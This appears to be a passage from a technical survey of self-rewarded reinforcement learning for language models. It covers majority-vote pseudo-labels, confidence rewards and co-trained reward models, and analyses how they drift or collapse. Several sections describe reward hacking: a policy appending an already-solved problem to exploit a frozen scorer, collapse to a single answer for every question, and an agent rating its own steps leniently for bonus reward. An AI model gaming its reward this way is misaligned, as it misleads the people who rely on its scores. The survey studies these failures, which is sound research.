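Some methods for language models compute the reward from the policy's own outputs, rather than with a separate trained classifier as in skill discovery. An answer scores well if it agrees with the policy's other answers to the same question, or if the policy gave it with high confidence. This reward has no parameters of its own, but it changes with every policy update because it depends on the policy. It needs no human labels or answer keys, unlike systems that train one model on labelled data both to answer and to judge.

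### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The policy samples many answers to a question, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, a training label that the model itself produces. If $a_i$ is the final answer in sample $i$ and $\hat a$ is the most frequent answer, the reward is

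$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After an update on these rewards, the policy answers again, and a new vote sets the next label.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem with 12, which is wrong, 60% of the time and with 15, which is right, 40% of the time. In a group of three, a sampled 12 agrees with the majority unless both of the other samples are 15, so it earns the reward with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. A sampled 15 earns it with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely.

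If $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer, the expected reward for the wrong answer exceeds that for the right one by $2p - 1$. This gap starts at 0.20 and grows to 0.60 when $p$ reaches 0.8, where the wrong answer receives 0.96 on average and the right one 0.36. An answer key would always give the wrong answer 0 and the right one 1. The snapshot test counts this as drift toward the achievable, because the reward has moved further from the key in favour of the policy's most frequent answer. Had the model started with 15 at 60%, the same updates would have moved the reward toward the key, because they don't depend on which answer is right.

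Larger groups make a wrong majority more likely here. The majority is wrong in 64.8% of groups of three, 73.3% of groups of nine and more than 90% of groups of 64, the size that Zuo and colleagues used. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labels from a limited number of samples are more reliable for some prompts than for others. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but it also makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right.

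### Convergence on the initial favourite

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, set out this tendency as a theorem. They start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and measure the penalty from the policy of the previous round. If $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer in round $k$, the best policy for that round multiplies its odds by a constant:

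$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at a probability of 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds. Real training takes a single gradient step per round and achieves only part of each increase. By the theorem, $p_k$ still converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of about $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. The policy eventually gives only the answer that was most likely at the start, although it may reach that answer by several lines of reasoning.

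The theorem assumes that every round's vote picks the same answer as the initial vote, and that each update raises the probability of the majority answer. He and colleagues also checked both assumptions by experiment. The first is plausible when groups are large and one answer is a clear favourite, but with groups of three, the right answer in the example wins 35% of votes at the start. Under the second, the probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, so the stated rate applies to rounds that run until they reach their best policy. The theorem also treats each problem separately, but a real network shares its parameters across problems, so training on one problem can change the favourite on another.

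Treating the reward as a constant during each update, as a semi-gradient does with a critic's target, doesn't prevent the convergence. Take a simpler reward, the probability $\pi(a)$ that one further sample gives the same answer $a$. The expected reward is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$, and the update with the reward held constant is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla \pi(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

This is exactly half the full gradient, so training raises the policy's own agreement score either way. Unlike a critic's target, the agreement score contains no reward from the environment that could correct it.

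### Gains while the favourite is usually right

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found large improvements. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its learning curve stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers.

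Some of the early gains in this kind of training come from the model learning to give usable responses rather than from better mathematics. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own confidence as its reward. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After training it solved 71.1%, compared with 74.7% when the reward was based on true answers. Learning to give usable responses probably accounts for most of that improvement.

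But better formatting may not explain everything. On problems from AMC, an easier competition, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model until its average accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. Accuracy could not have passed that level if the model's most common answer to every problem had stayed the same, so some of those answers must have changed from wrong to right. Another study, by He and colleagues, produced such a change deliberately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right. This fits Ding's finding that some shared parameters protect against collapse.

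Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. When the label was wrong, the model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match it either, so they correctly received no reward.

That figure overstates how good the reward is. Suppose 20% of samples give one wrong answer, 10% give the right answer, and the rest scatter over many other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer with 20%. The reward is correct for the 70% of samples that are scattered, but it reinforces only wrong samples and makes the right answer less likely, along with the scattered ones. Scattered answers may still help, because the winning wrong answer can change from vote to vote, and then no single wrong answer is reinforced consistently.

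### One answer for every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer with the same reward and called the method self-rewarded training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per question and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. With either 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 old AIME problems, the model's best score was about double its starting score and roughly matched the best score from training on true answers.

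On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on the test problems instead peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final score from training with true answers, and then collapsed. When accuracy collapsed, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

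The KL penalty was far too weak to stop this. Its weight was 0.001, so a gain of 1 in reward could offset the penalty for a divergence of 1,000.

Under the theorem, the policy would have kept its own favoured answer to each problem. But a policy that gives the same answer to every problem wins every vote without solving anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, mention the case of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. The target has then drifted to about the easiest output possible. A leaning toward the same answer on all problems can cause this collapse, as Ding found in a small Transformer.

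He et al. tried to avoid the collapse by tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the most stable settings combined, it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that the rise and fall is a basic limit of rewards computed from the policy, and that the starting model determines when the fall begins.

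The results varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout the run. It might also have failed with longer training. The step at which a model collapses is a useful measurement because, across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

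Using an entropy reward, He and colleagues trained the same small model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

#### Harder problems have more false majorities

Rewarding the majority answer is riskiest on hard questions, where the model has the most to learn. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a reason. On complex problems, the same systematic error can appear in more samples than the right answer does, and a majority vote discards all the information in the minority answers.

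The gains are smaller on harder problems. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level, from 25.9% to 71.2%, but by only 17 points on the hardest, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs short final answers a program can compare. Confidence rewards also work for open-ended text, because they use only the probabilities the model gives to its next tokens. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each one's settings separately, and found that they fail in different ways.

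| Reward | What earns a high score | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability | Repetitive text |

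Arithmetic explains the last three. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35, while a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003. A reward based on the product of these probabilities therefore favours short answers regardless of content. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but rewards padding. If 10 uncertain tokens have an average entropy of 0.3, adding 90 repeated tokens that the model predicts with certainty lowers the average to 0.03.

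Self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues used, measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$ and averages over the answer $y$:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, the score is 0 when both are equally likely, 0.51 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 at 99% and 1%.

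Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty as the reward, and to 63.6% with either the true answers or a vote. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks unlike the training data, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards slightly lowered it.

Whether the gradient flows through the score matters for self-certainty, but not for the simple agreement reward. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty directly as a loss, performance collapsed. A direct gradient can sharpen every next-token distribution without changing the quality of the answer, whereas the policy gradient can only make high-scoring answers more frequent.

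#### A frozen scorer did worse

Zhao and colleagues also compared a scorer that kept changing with the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around step 100, the policy trained on the frozen scorer learned to append an extra problem, already solved, to each answer. This raised its score because the frozen model was very confident about the added text. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. In contrast, the policy that computed self-certainty with its current parameters trained stably.

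Shafayat and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They computed majority-vote labels once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed. Training was much more stable than when labels were recomputed along the way, and the model performed about as well.

One experiment froze the labels and the other froze the confidence scorer. With a fixed label, the policy can earn the reward for a question only by giving the labeled answer. A fixed confidence scorer rates any text, so the policy can search for text the scorer overrates, as agents did with the frozen reward model in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games. Recomputing the score stopped this in Zhao and colleagues' run, but it doesn't prevent a slower decline, which He and colleagues found with self-certainty too.

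### Slowing the labels down

Fixed labels stop the target from moving but leave its errors in place. In the example, a fixed vote that came out as 12 would reward 12 for the rest of training. Shafayat and colleagues tried two other remedies. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with true answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems. The other was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how often the starting model gave its most frequent answer. The model then kept improving for three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained with true answers on the whole set. However, this works by leaving out the problems on which the model's answers disagree, where it has the most to gain.

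Small training sets also avoid the collapse. He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set soon stops changing the model, because once all the samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward and the gradient vanishes. The model can still settle on wrong answers. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems, most of which had a wrong majority answer. After 100 steps every training label was wrong, yet the model's scores on other competition problems had improved. The wrong labels are harmless if the 32 problems serve only as practice, but in test-time training the model is scored on those same problems.

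*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting the majority answer as a positive label only when the consensus is strong, and adding negative labels to rule out other answers. A threshold of 75% would usually exclude the problem with a 60:40 split, at least in large groups. It would still accept a wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time.

#### A second wording and a slower teacher

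*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to label a question without using the model's current answers to that same question. In the first, the model answers the question and a rephrased copy of it, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. In the second, the votes come from a teacher, which is a slowly changing average of past policies. The third combines the two.

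Rephrasing helps only if it changes the model's most likely answer. If the model gives the wrong answer, 12, with 60% probability under both wordings, the majority label from the other wording's three answers is 12 in 64.8% of cases. Answering 12 then earns 0.648 on average and the correct answer, 15, earns 0.352, so the push toward 12 rises from 0.20 to 0.296. But if the model favours 15 by 60% to 40% under the new wording, labels from the new wording push the original toward 15, labels from the original push the new wording toward 12, and the two pushes tend to cancel in the shared parameters. Rephrasing therefore counteracts mistakes that depend on wording, but not mistakes in the underlying mathematics. The slow teacher delays the loop but eventually follows the policy too.

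Zhang and colleagues report stable training and modest gains. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with a plain majority vote, 81.2% with rephrasing, 80.8% with a teacher, 81.4% with both, and 82.6% with true answers. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, all three versions scored below the plain vote's 15.8%, and the combined version scored 13.3%.

### Checking answers with tools

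A check that doesn't depend on the policy can overturn a wrong majority. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and compares the program's output with the solution's final answer. An answer that passes gets extra weight in the vote. If six of ten samples give the wrong answer, 12, four give the right answer, 15, and only the right ones pass, any weight above 1.5 makes 15 the label that training reinforces.

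For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.8% with the checks and 15.8% with a plain vote. The gains were smaller on easier benchmarks, at 2 points on AMC and 1.6 on MATH-500. Within MATH-500, the checks made almost no difference on the easiest level and added 2 points on the hardest. One would expect this pattern if the checks mainly correct false majorities. But the model that writes the program can misread the problem the same way the policy did, and running the code won't reveal that mistake.

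He et al. trained a policy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and which is much easier to check than to solve. The reward came from the policy's own judgements of its solutions, made in response to a separate prompt. The accuracy of these judgements fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, and then recovered, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The method clearly beat an entropy reward. An instruction-tuned model succeeded with either of two judging prompts, but the base model succeeded with only one.

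### Exploration can't correct a wrong majority

A tool check can't select a right answer that the policy no longer produces. Many methods therefore add an exploration term, which keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong such a term has to be. They follow the average gradient on a single problem, using the simple agreement reward plus a pull of strength $c$ toward giving every answer the same probability. They treat three or more answers, but their equation is easy to solve for two. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer and $z$ its log-odds, then

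$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (2p-1)\,\big(2p(1-p) - c\big)$$

Without exploration, $c = 0$ and any lead grows until $p$ reaches 1. With $c = 0.3$, the wrong answer rises from 60% to about 82% and stays there, leaving the right answer at 18%. With $c$ above 0.5, the two answers end up equally likely. The right answer never overtakes the wrong one, because the rate of change is zero at $p = 0.5$.

Hwang and Hwang proved this for any number of answers, provided that the exploration term treats them all alike. If two answers ever became equally likely, the reward and the exploration term would affect them equally from then on, so the less likely answer can never become the more likely one. This kind of exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can't make the right answer the most likely if it wasn't already. The proof covers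 exact average gradients for one problem. In practice, sampling noise or learning on other problems can still change which answer is most likely.

With ten possible answers, a pull weaker than 0.1 leads almost every starting policy to favour the answer it initially preferred, and a pull stronger than about 0.28 always leads to an even spread. Between these values, the outcome depends on the size of the initial lead, so exploration is easiest early in training. Raising the sampling temperature changes only the speed of the collapse.

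#### A bonus for rare answers

Another form of exploration adds a bonus to the reward for rare answers. Suppose the bonus is $c$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. When one sample in a group of $G$ disagrees with all the others, its agreement reward is 1 lower than theirs and its bonus is $c\log(G-1)$ higher. The bonus therefore prevents complete collapse only if $c$ is greater than $1/\log(G-1)$, the threshold Hwang and Hwang give. This is 0.37 for groups of 16.

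The threshold also depends on where the bonus enters the update. Many of these experiments use GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the group average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Near collapse, that deviation is small, so the division magnifies the penalty for disagreeing. It also magnifies a bonus added before the division, so a bonus added afterwards needs a coefficient about two to three times larger.

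Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Adding it before the division prevented the collapse and increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples. Single-sample accuracy was lower than in training without the bonus, because the policy no longer concentrated on its most likely answers.

The surviving right answers are useful only if there is some way to recognise them. With the right answer held at 18%, each answer verified by a tool would have to count as at least 4.5 votes to overturn the majority in a typical large group. If the policy had collapsed completely, no weight would be large enough because there would be no right answers left to verify.

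## Reward models updated during language-model training

A separate reward model can identify a correct answer that majority voting would reject, provided its scores stay accurate as the policy changes. The scores of frozen reward models often become inaccurate because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those the models were trained on. Updating the reward model during the run keeps its training data current, but every update needs new labels, and the source of those labels largely determines whether the target drifts.

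### Labels from an answer key

In mathematics, a simple program can check a final answer against the answer key. Such checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones that they can't parse. *Cooper* reports a test of one checker on 1,098 answers, 549 of them right. The checker accepted 345 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and rejected the other 204 right answers. A learned reward model handles unusual formats better, but a policy can learn to exploit it.

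The Cooper system uses both. A reward model with about 1.5 billion parameters reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and its score trains the policy. The checker helps to produce the pairs that retrain the reward model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The system picks one of the answers that the checker accepts, at random, as the better half of a pair.
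3. An assistant model, which is a copy of the policy's starting model, rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result. If the checker doesn't reject the new version, the assistant tries again.
4. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward model skips any question that yields no valid pair.

The researchers trained two small policies on 10,000 problems with Cooper, with a frozen copy of its reward model, or with the checker alone. With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward approached 1.0. With Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

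| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, five benchmarks | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63 | 54.57 | 29.58 | 38.50 |
| Checker alone | 57.55 | 57.48 | 34.20 | 42.19 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70 | 29.17 | 20.70 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.05 | 58.02 | 34.88 | 42.69 |

The five-benchmark columns are plain averages of the individual scores. The paper instead reports 54.93 for the Qwen starting model and 38.91 for the frozen reward model, which don't match the averages of its own scores.

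The evidence against freezing the reward model is strong, because both policies trained on the frozen model ended far below their starting points. The evidence for Cooper over the plain checker is much weaker, because Cooper's average lead is only about half a point and another training run might reverse it.

The better answer in Cooper's labels has to match the answer key, so a change in the policy can't count as an improvement by itself. But the policy's ability affects how many labels each problem produces. If the checker accepts 63% of correct answers, a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time yields at least one accepted answer in 88% of groups of 16, compared with fewer than 10% for a problem it solves 1% of the time. The reward model therefore learns mostly from problems the policy solves more often, and its shared parameters could carry errors over to the rest.

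Another risk is that the reward model could learn to detect signs of rewriting and neglect the mathematics, because every wrong answer in the new pairs is a rewritten text. Neither problem seems to have done serious damage, since the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed benchmark, stayed around 89.7% throughout training and fluctuated by less than half a point.

### One model that answers and judges

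Other systems put the policy and the judge in the same network. SPARK, introduced by Liu, Zang and colleagues in 2025 for reasoning tasks, takes the policy's answers after a checker has marked them and reuses them to train the model as a judge. According to Batjargal and Tomuro, the model learns to predict whether an answer is right, to choose the better of two answers, and to repair a wrong one. The checker decides which answer is better, so a change in the policy's answers doesn't by itself earn them a better rating.

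*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to open-ended requests that have no answer key. Each training batch mixes three tasks. On reasoning problems, the answer key determines the reward. On preference data, the model scores several existing answers and receives a higher reward the more closely its ranking matches the recorded one. This reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the recorded order is A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the reward is $1/3$.

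On open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, reads them all in one prompt and gives each a score, which becomes that answer's reward. Because the policy is also the judge, a change in how it scores answers changes its training target. Raising every score equally has no effect, since GRPO compares each answer with the group average. The model also gets no direct reward for scoring its own answers generously, because its scoring is rewarded only on the preference data. But training it towards the answers it scores highly still changes the parameters it uses for judging.

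Lu and colleagues included outside preference data to keep the model from exploiting its own judgements. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.55 for a separately trained reward model. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored 16.46 on recent AIME problems, compared with 12.08 for a policy trained with the separate reward model. The outside data evidently kept the model's judging from collapsing, but a single average can't show whether the model came to overrate its usual kind of answer.

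### Policy drift in a shared adapter

Batjargal and Tomuro tested SPARK's approach on computer programs. As mentioned earlier, the policy moved about 34 times as far from its starting point as a control did. The weights they trained, called an adapter, made up just under 1% of the model.

In each iteration, the model wrote solutions to 311 short Python problems, unit tests scored them, and GRPO updated the adapter. The model then trained on choosing the passing program from a pair and on repairing a failing one. Repair had twenty times the weight of comparison. The control run left out this second phase.

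By the fifth iteration, the average length of the co-trained model's programs in the GRPO updates had fallen from 185 tokens to 95, while the control's stayed near 180. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that the one-token answers of the comparison task had pulled the adapter toward short outputs. On 100 held-out problems from the same collection, the co-trained model succeeded in 62.8% of attempts and the control in 63.6%. On HumanEval, the control peaked at 81.6% before returning to its starting score, while the co-trained model ended below that score. The co-trained model's pass rate on the training problems still climbed to 69.6% by the sixth iteration. Its repair skill didn't improve, with 4 of 34 attempts succeeding at the start and 3 of 36 at the end.

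All of this drift is in the policy, since unit tests supplied the reward. A snapshot test of the model's judging would need a record of how each version ranks the same programs, but the study measured only the divergence, output length, repairs and test results.

The cause of the policy drift is also uncertain, because the co-trained model received more updates than the control, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not run a control with an equal number. They also note that repair dominated the extra training, so a different mixture might behave differently. As a remedy, they propose giving the judge its own adapter. In a system like URPO, where the same weights are used for answering and judging, policy drift of this size could easily change the reward too.

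### Treating the newer answer as the better one

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* describes a method that needs no checker or new human labels. The method divides about 60,000 prompts into three parts. The policy first trains on one part with the original reward model. The old and new versions of the policy then answer prompts from the second part, and the method labels the new version's answer as better. The reward model trains on these pairs, and the policy then trains on the third part with the updated reward model.

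Here any change in the policy counts as an improvement by definition, because the labels prefer the new policy's episodes to the old one's. Suppose the household robot used to finish half its episodes with a clean floor and half with a working clock, and an update raises the share of clean floors to 90%. In a random pair of episodes, the new robot cleans the floor and the old one repairs the clock 45% of the time, while the reverse happens 5% of the time. The labels therefore favour the floor nine to one, and a reward model fitted to them scores the floor $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, above the clock, even though the robot's owner preferred the clock by 2.2.

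The general rule follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Among pairs that contain answers $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ came from the new policy are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The fitted gap in score is the logarithm of these odds, so a reward model that can fit every answer separately ends up with

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

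An answer's score then measures how much more likely the update made that answer. If the update reached the best policy for the old reward, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{r_{\text{old}}/\beta}$, and the new reward would equal $r_{\text{old}}/\beta$ plus a constant, so it would contain no new information about what people want.

In practice, updates stop short of that optimum, so the labels depend on what was easy for the policy to change. If the old reward favoured a working clock but the robot hardly learned to repair one, the clock's new score would barely rise, and the reward model's target would drift toward what the policy can achieve.

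Mutual-Taught has several safeguards against bad labels. It discards a pair if the old reward model scored the newer answer lower by more than one standard deviation of the old policy's scores. With a standard deviation of 1, this would remove the pairs that wrongly favour the floor by 2.2. But the standard deviation is calculated across all prompts, and if differences between prompts raise it to 3, the pairs stay. The method also mixes in comparisons labelled by the original reward model and starts each new reward model from the original. These measures limit how far the reward can move, but they also preserve the original model's mistakes.

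The results were better than the idealised calculation suggests. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of training with a frozen reward model. A different policy, Mistral-7B, reached 46.8% when trained with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original. A network shares parameters across answers, so it can generalise from its training pairs and may learn something useful from them even if a model that stored a separate score for each answer would not.

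The updated reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7. Scores for chat, difficult chat and safety fell after the first update, and of these three only difficult chat finished above its original level. The researchers attribute the difference between categories to the policy, which was already better at reasoning and therefore produced better training pairs there. If they are right, the reward model learned most where the policy was most capable, but its greater accuracy on reasoning problems doesn't mean that it overrates reasoning.

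### Labels from the reward model's own scores

A reward model can also generate its own training labels by scoring the current policy's answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer in each group to the lowest-scoring one. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an additional input. These are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a question and an answer. R2M trains only the layers that combine the hidden states with the text and produce the final score.

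These labels widen any existing gap between the reward model's scores. If the reward model mistakenly scores the floor 0.2 above the clock, one Bradley-Terry step of size 1 widens the gap to 1.1, and another widens it to 1.6. The same steps would strengthen a correct preference. Majority voting similarly strengthens the leading answer, but these labels depend on score rather than frequency, so a rare answer with a high score beats a common one with a low score. The labels don't count a change in the policy as an improvement in itself, but the change determines which of the reward model's existing preferences receive further training.

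Despite this, the accuracy of R2M's reward model on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% for the original model to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy. The extremes of a group are probably easier to rank than a typical pair, so the labels may be more accurate than the reward model is on average. The hidden states also contribute information. With the Llama policy, full R2M had a 34.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise and 28.4% with an ordinary frozen reward model.

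The extra input complicates any test for drift. A fixed answer's score now depends on the policy that processes it, so the score can change after a policy update even if the reward model's parameters stay the same. A snapshot therefore has to include both networks.

R2M also has a term that sharpens the differences within a group. The term first rescales the scores to a standard spread, so it treats a group whose scores differ by 0.01 like one whose scores differ by 1. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors average out under this term. Systematic errors, such as a slight preference for long answers, would not average out.

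#### Comparing answers with a learned average

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a method called SAVE, which sets each answer against an expected score for its prompt. A small addition to the reward model estimates the average score $V(x)$ that the current policy's answers to prompt $x$ will earn. The method then computes

$$a(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

and treats an answer as good if $a$ is positive and bad if it is negative, after discarding answers close to the average. Training moves the good answers' scores up and the bad answers' scores down.

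The dividing line is the average reward, which moves with the policy. If the reward model gives the clock 1.1 and the floor $-1.1$, a robot that repairs clocks in 20% of episodes has an average of $-0.66$. The clock is then 1.76 above average and the floor only 0.44 below. Once the robot repairs clocks in 80% of episodes, the clock is only 0.44 above average. Frequent outcomes therefore lie close to the line, where the filter may discard them. This means the method does not inherently favor frequent outcomes. However, a reward model that starts out wrongly scoring the floor above the clock will label the clock as bad.

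The order of the updates also matters. SAVE retrains the reward model on a batch of answers, then rescores the same batch to train the policy. An answer that the old scores favoured earns an even higher reward once it has been used as a positive example. This is one way a policy can get credit for influencing its reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on six benchmarks. These are the averages with answers from a Qwen3 policy of about 4 billion parameters:

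| How the reward model trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring answer against lowest-scoring | 76.1% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |
| SAVE with the group's actual mean as the dividing line | 68.6% |

The gain is a modest 1.3 points, and only 0.7 with a smaller policy. The last row shows how easily self-labelling can fail. Unless all the scores are equal, some answers in every group score below the group's mean, so the method has to label them bad even if every answer is good. With a learned average, all of a group's scores can fall on the same side, in which case SAVE skips the group.

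### An agent that marks its own steps

Agents that browse websites or carry out household tasks often receive a reward only at the end of a task. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guide, a method in which the agent rates its own progress as positive, neutral or negative before each action. Self-Guide feeds the rating back to the agent as advice, then converts it into a reward of 0.1, 0 or $-0.1$ and adds it to the task reward.

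This resembles the cooperative training in the two-outcome example. The same policy writes the assessments and takes the actions, and a single update makes everything in a high-reward episode more likely, including the favorable assessments. Episodes in one test environment can last 50 steps. With a reward of 1 for success, an agent that approves of every step could earn 5 by failing after 50 steps but only 2 by succeeding in ten.

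Wang and colleagues recognised that such a bonus can change which behaviour is best, so they limited it with a schedule. For the first 40 training steps, the assessments served only as advice. They then phased in the bonus over ten steps, kept it at full strength for twenty and phased it out over another ten. The rest of the training used only the task reward.

The schedule made a large difference on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. A model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 32.0% of tasks when trained on the task reward alone, 49.2% with the assessments as advice, and 56.3% with the full method. Using the assessments as rewards from the start gave only 39.7%, and never withdrawing them gave 53.2%. Most of the improvement over training on the task reward alone came from the advice, which leaves the reward unchanged.

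The researchers also paired a fixed policy with advice from successive stages of training. Later advice helped more, which suggests that the agent's assessments became more useful. The result doesn't show whether the agent also came to rate actions more leniently, particularly those it took often.

### Shortcuts shared by the policy and its evaluator

When a policy and a reward model learn from each other's outputs, both can settle on a feature that is easy to produce and easy to detect, even if it has little to do with quality. For example, if good answers have headings slightly more often than bad ones, the reward model may give higher scores to answers with headings, and the policy will add them to every answer.

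Once every answer has headings, the reward model's credit for them cancels out of every difference in score, so new comparisons provide no gradient to reduce it. The agreement between the policy and the reward model may look like progress because the reward is high and the reward model's error is low.

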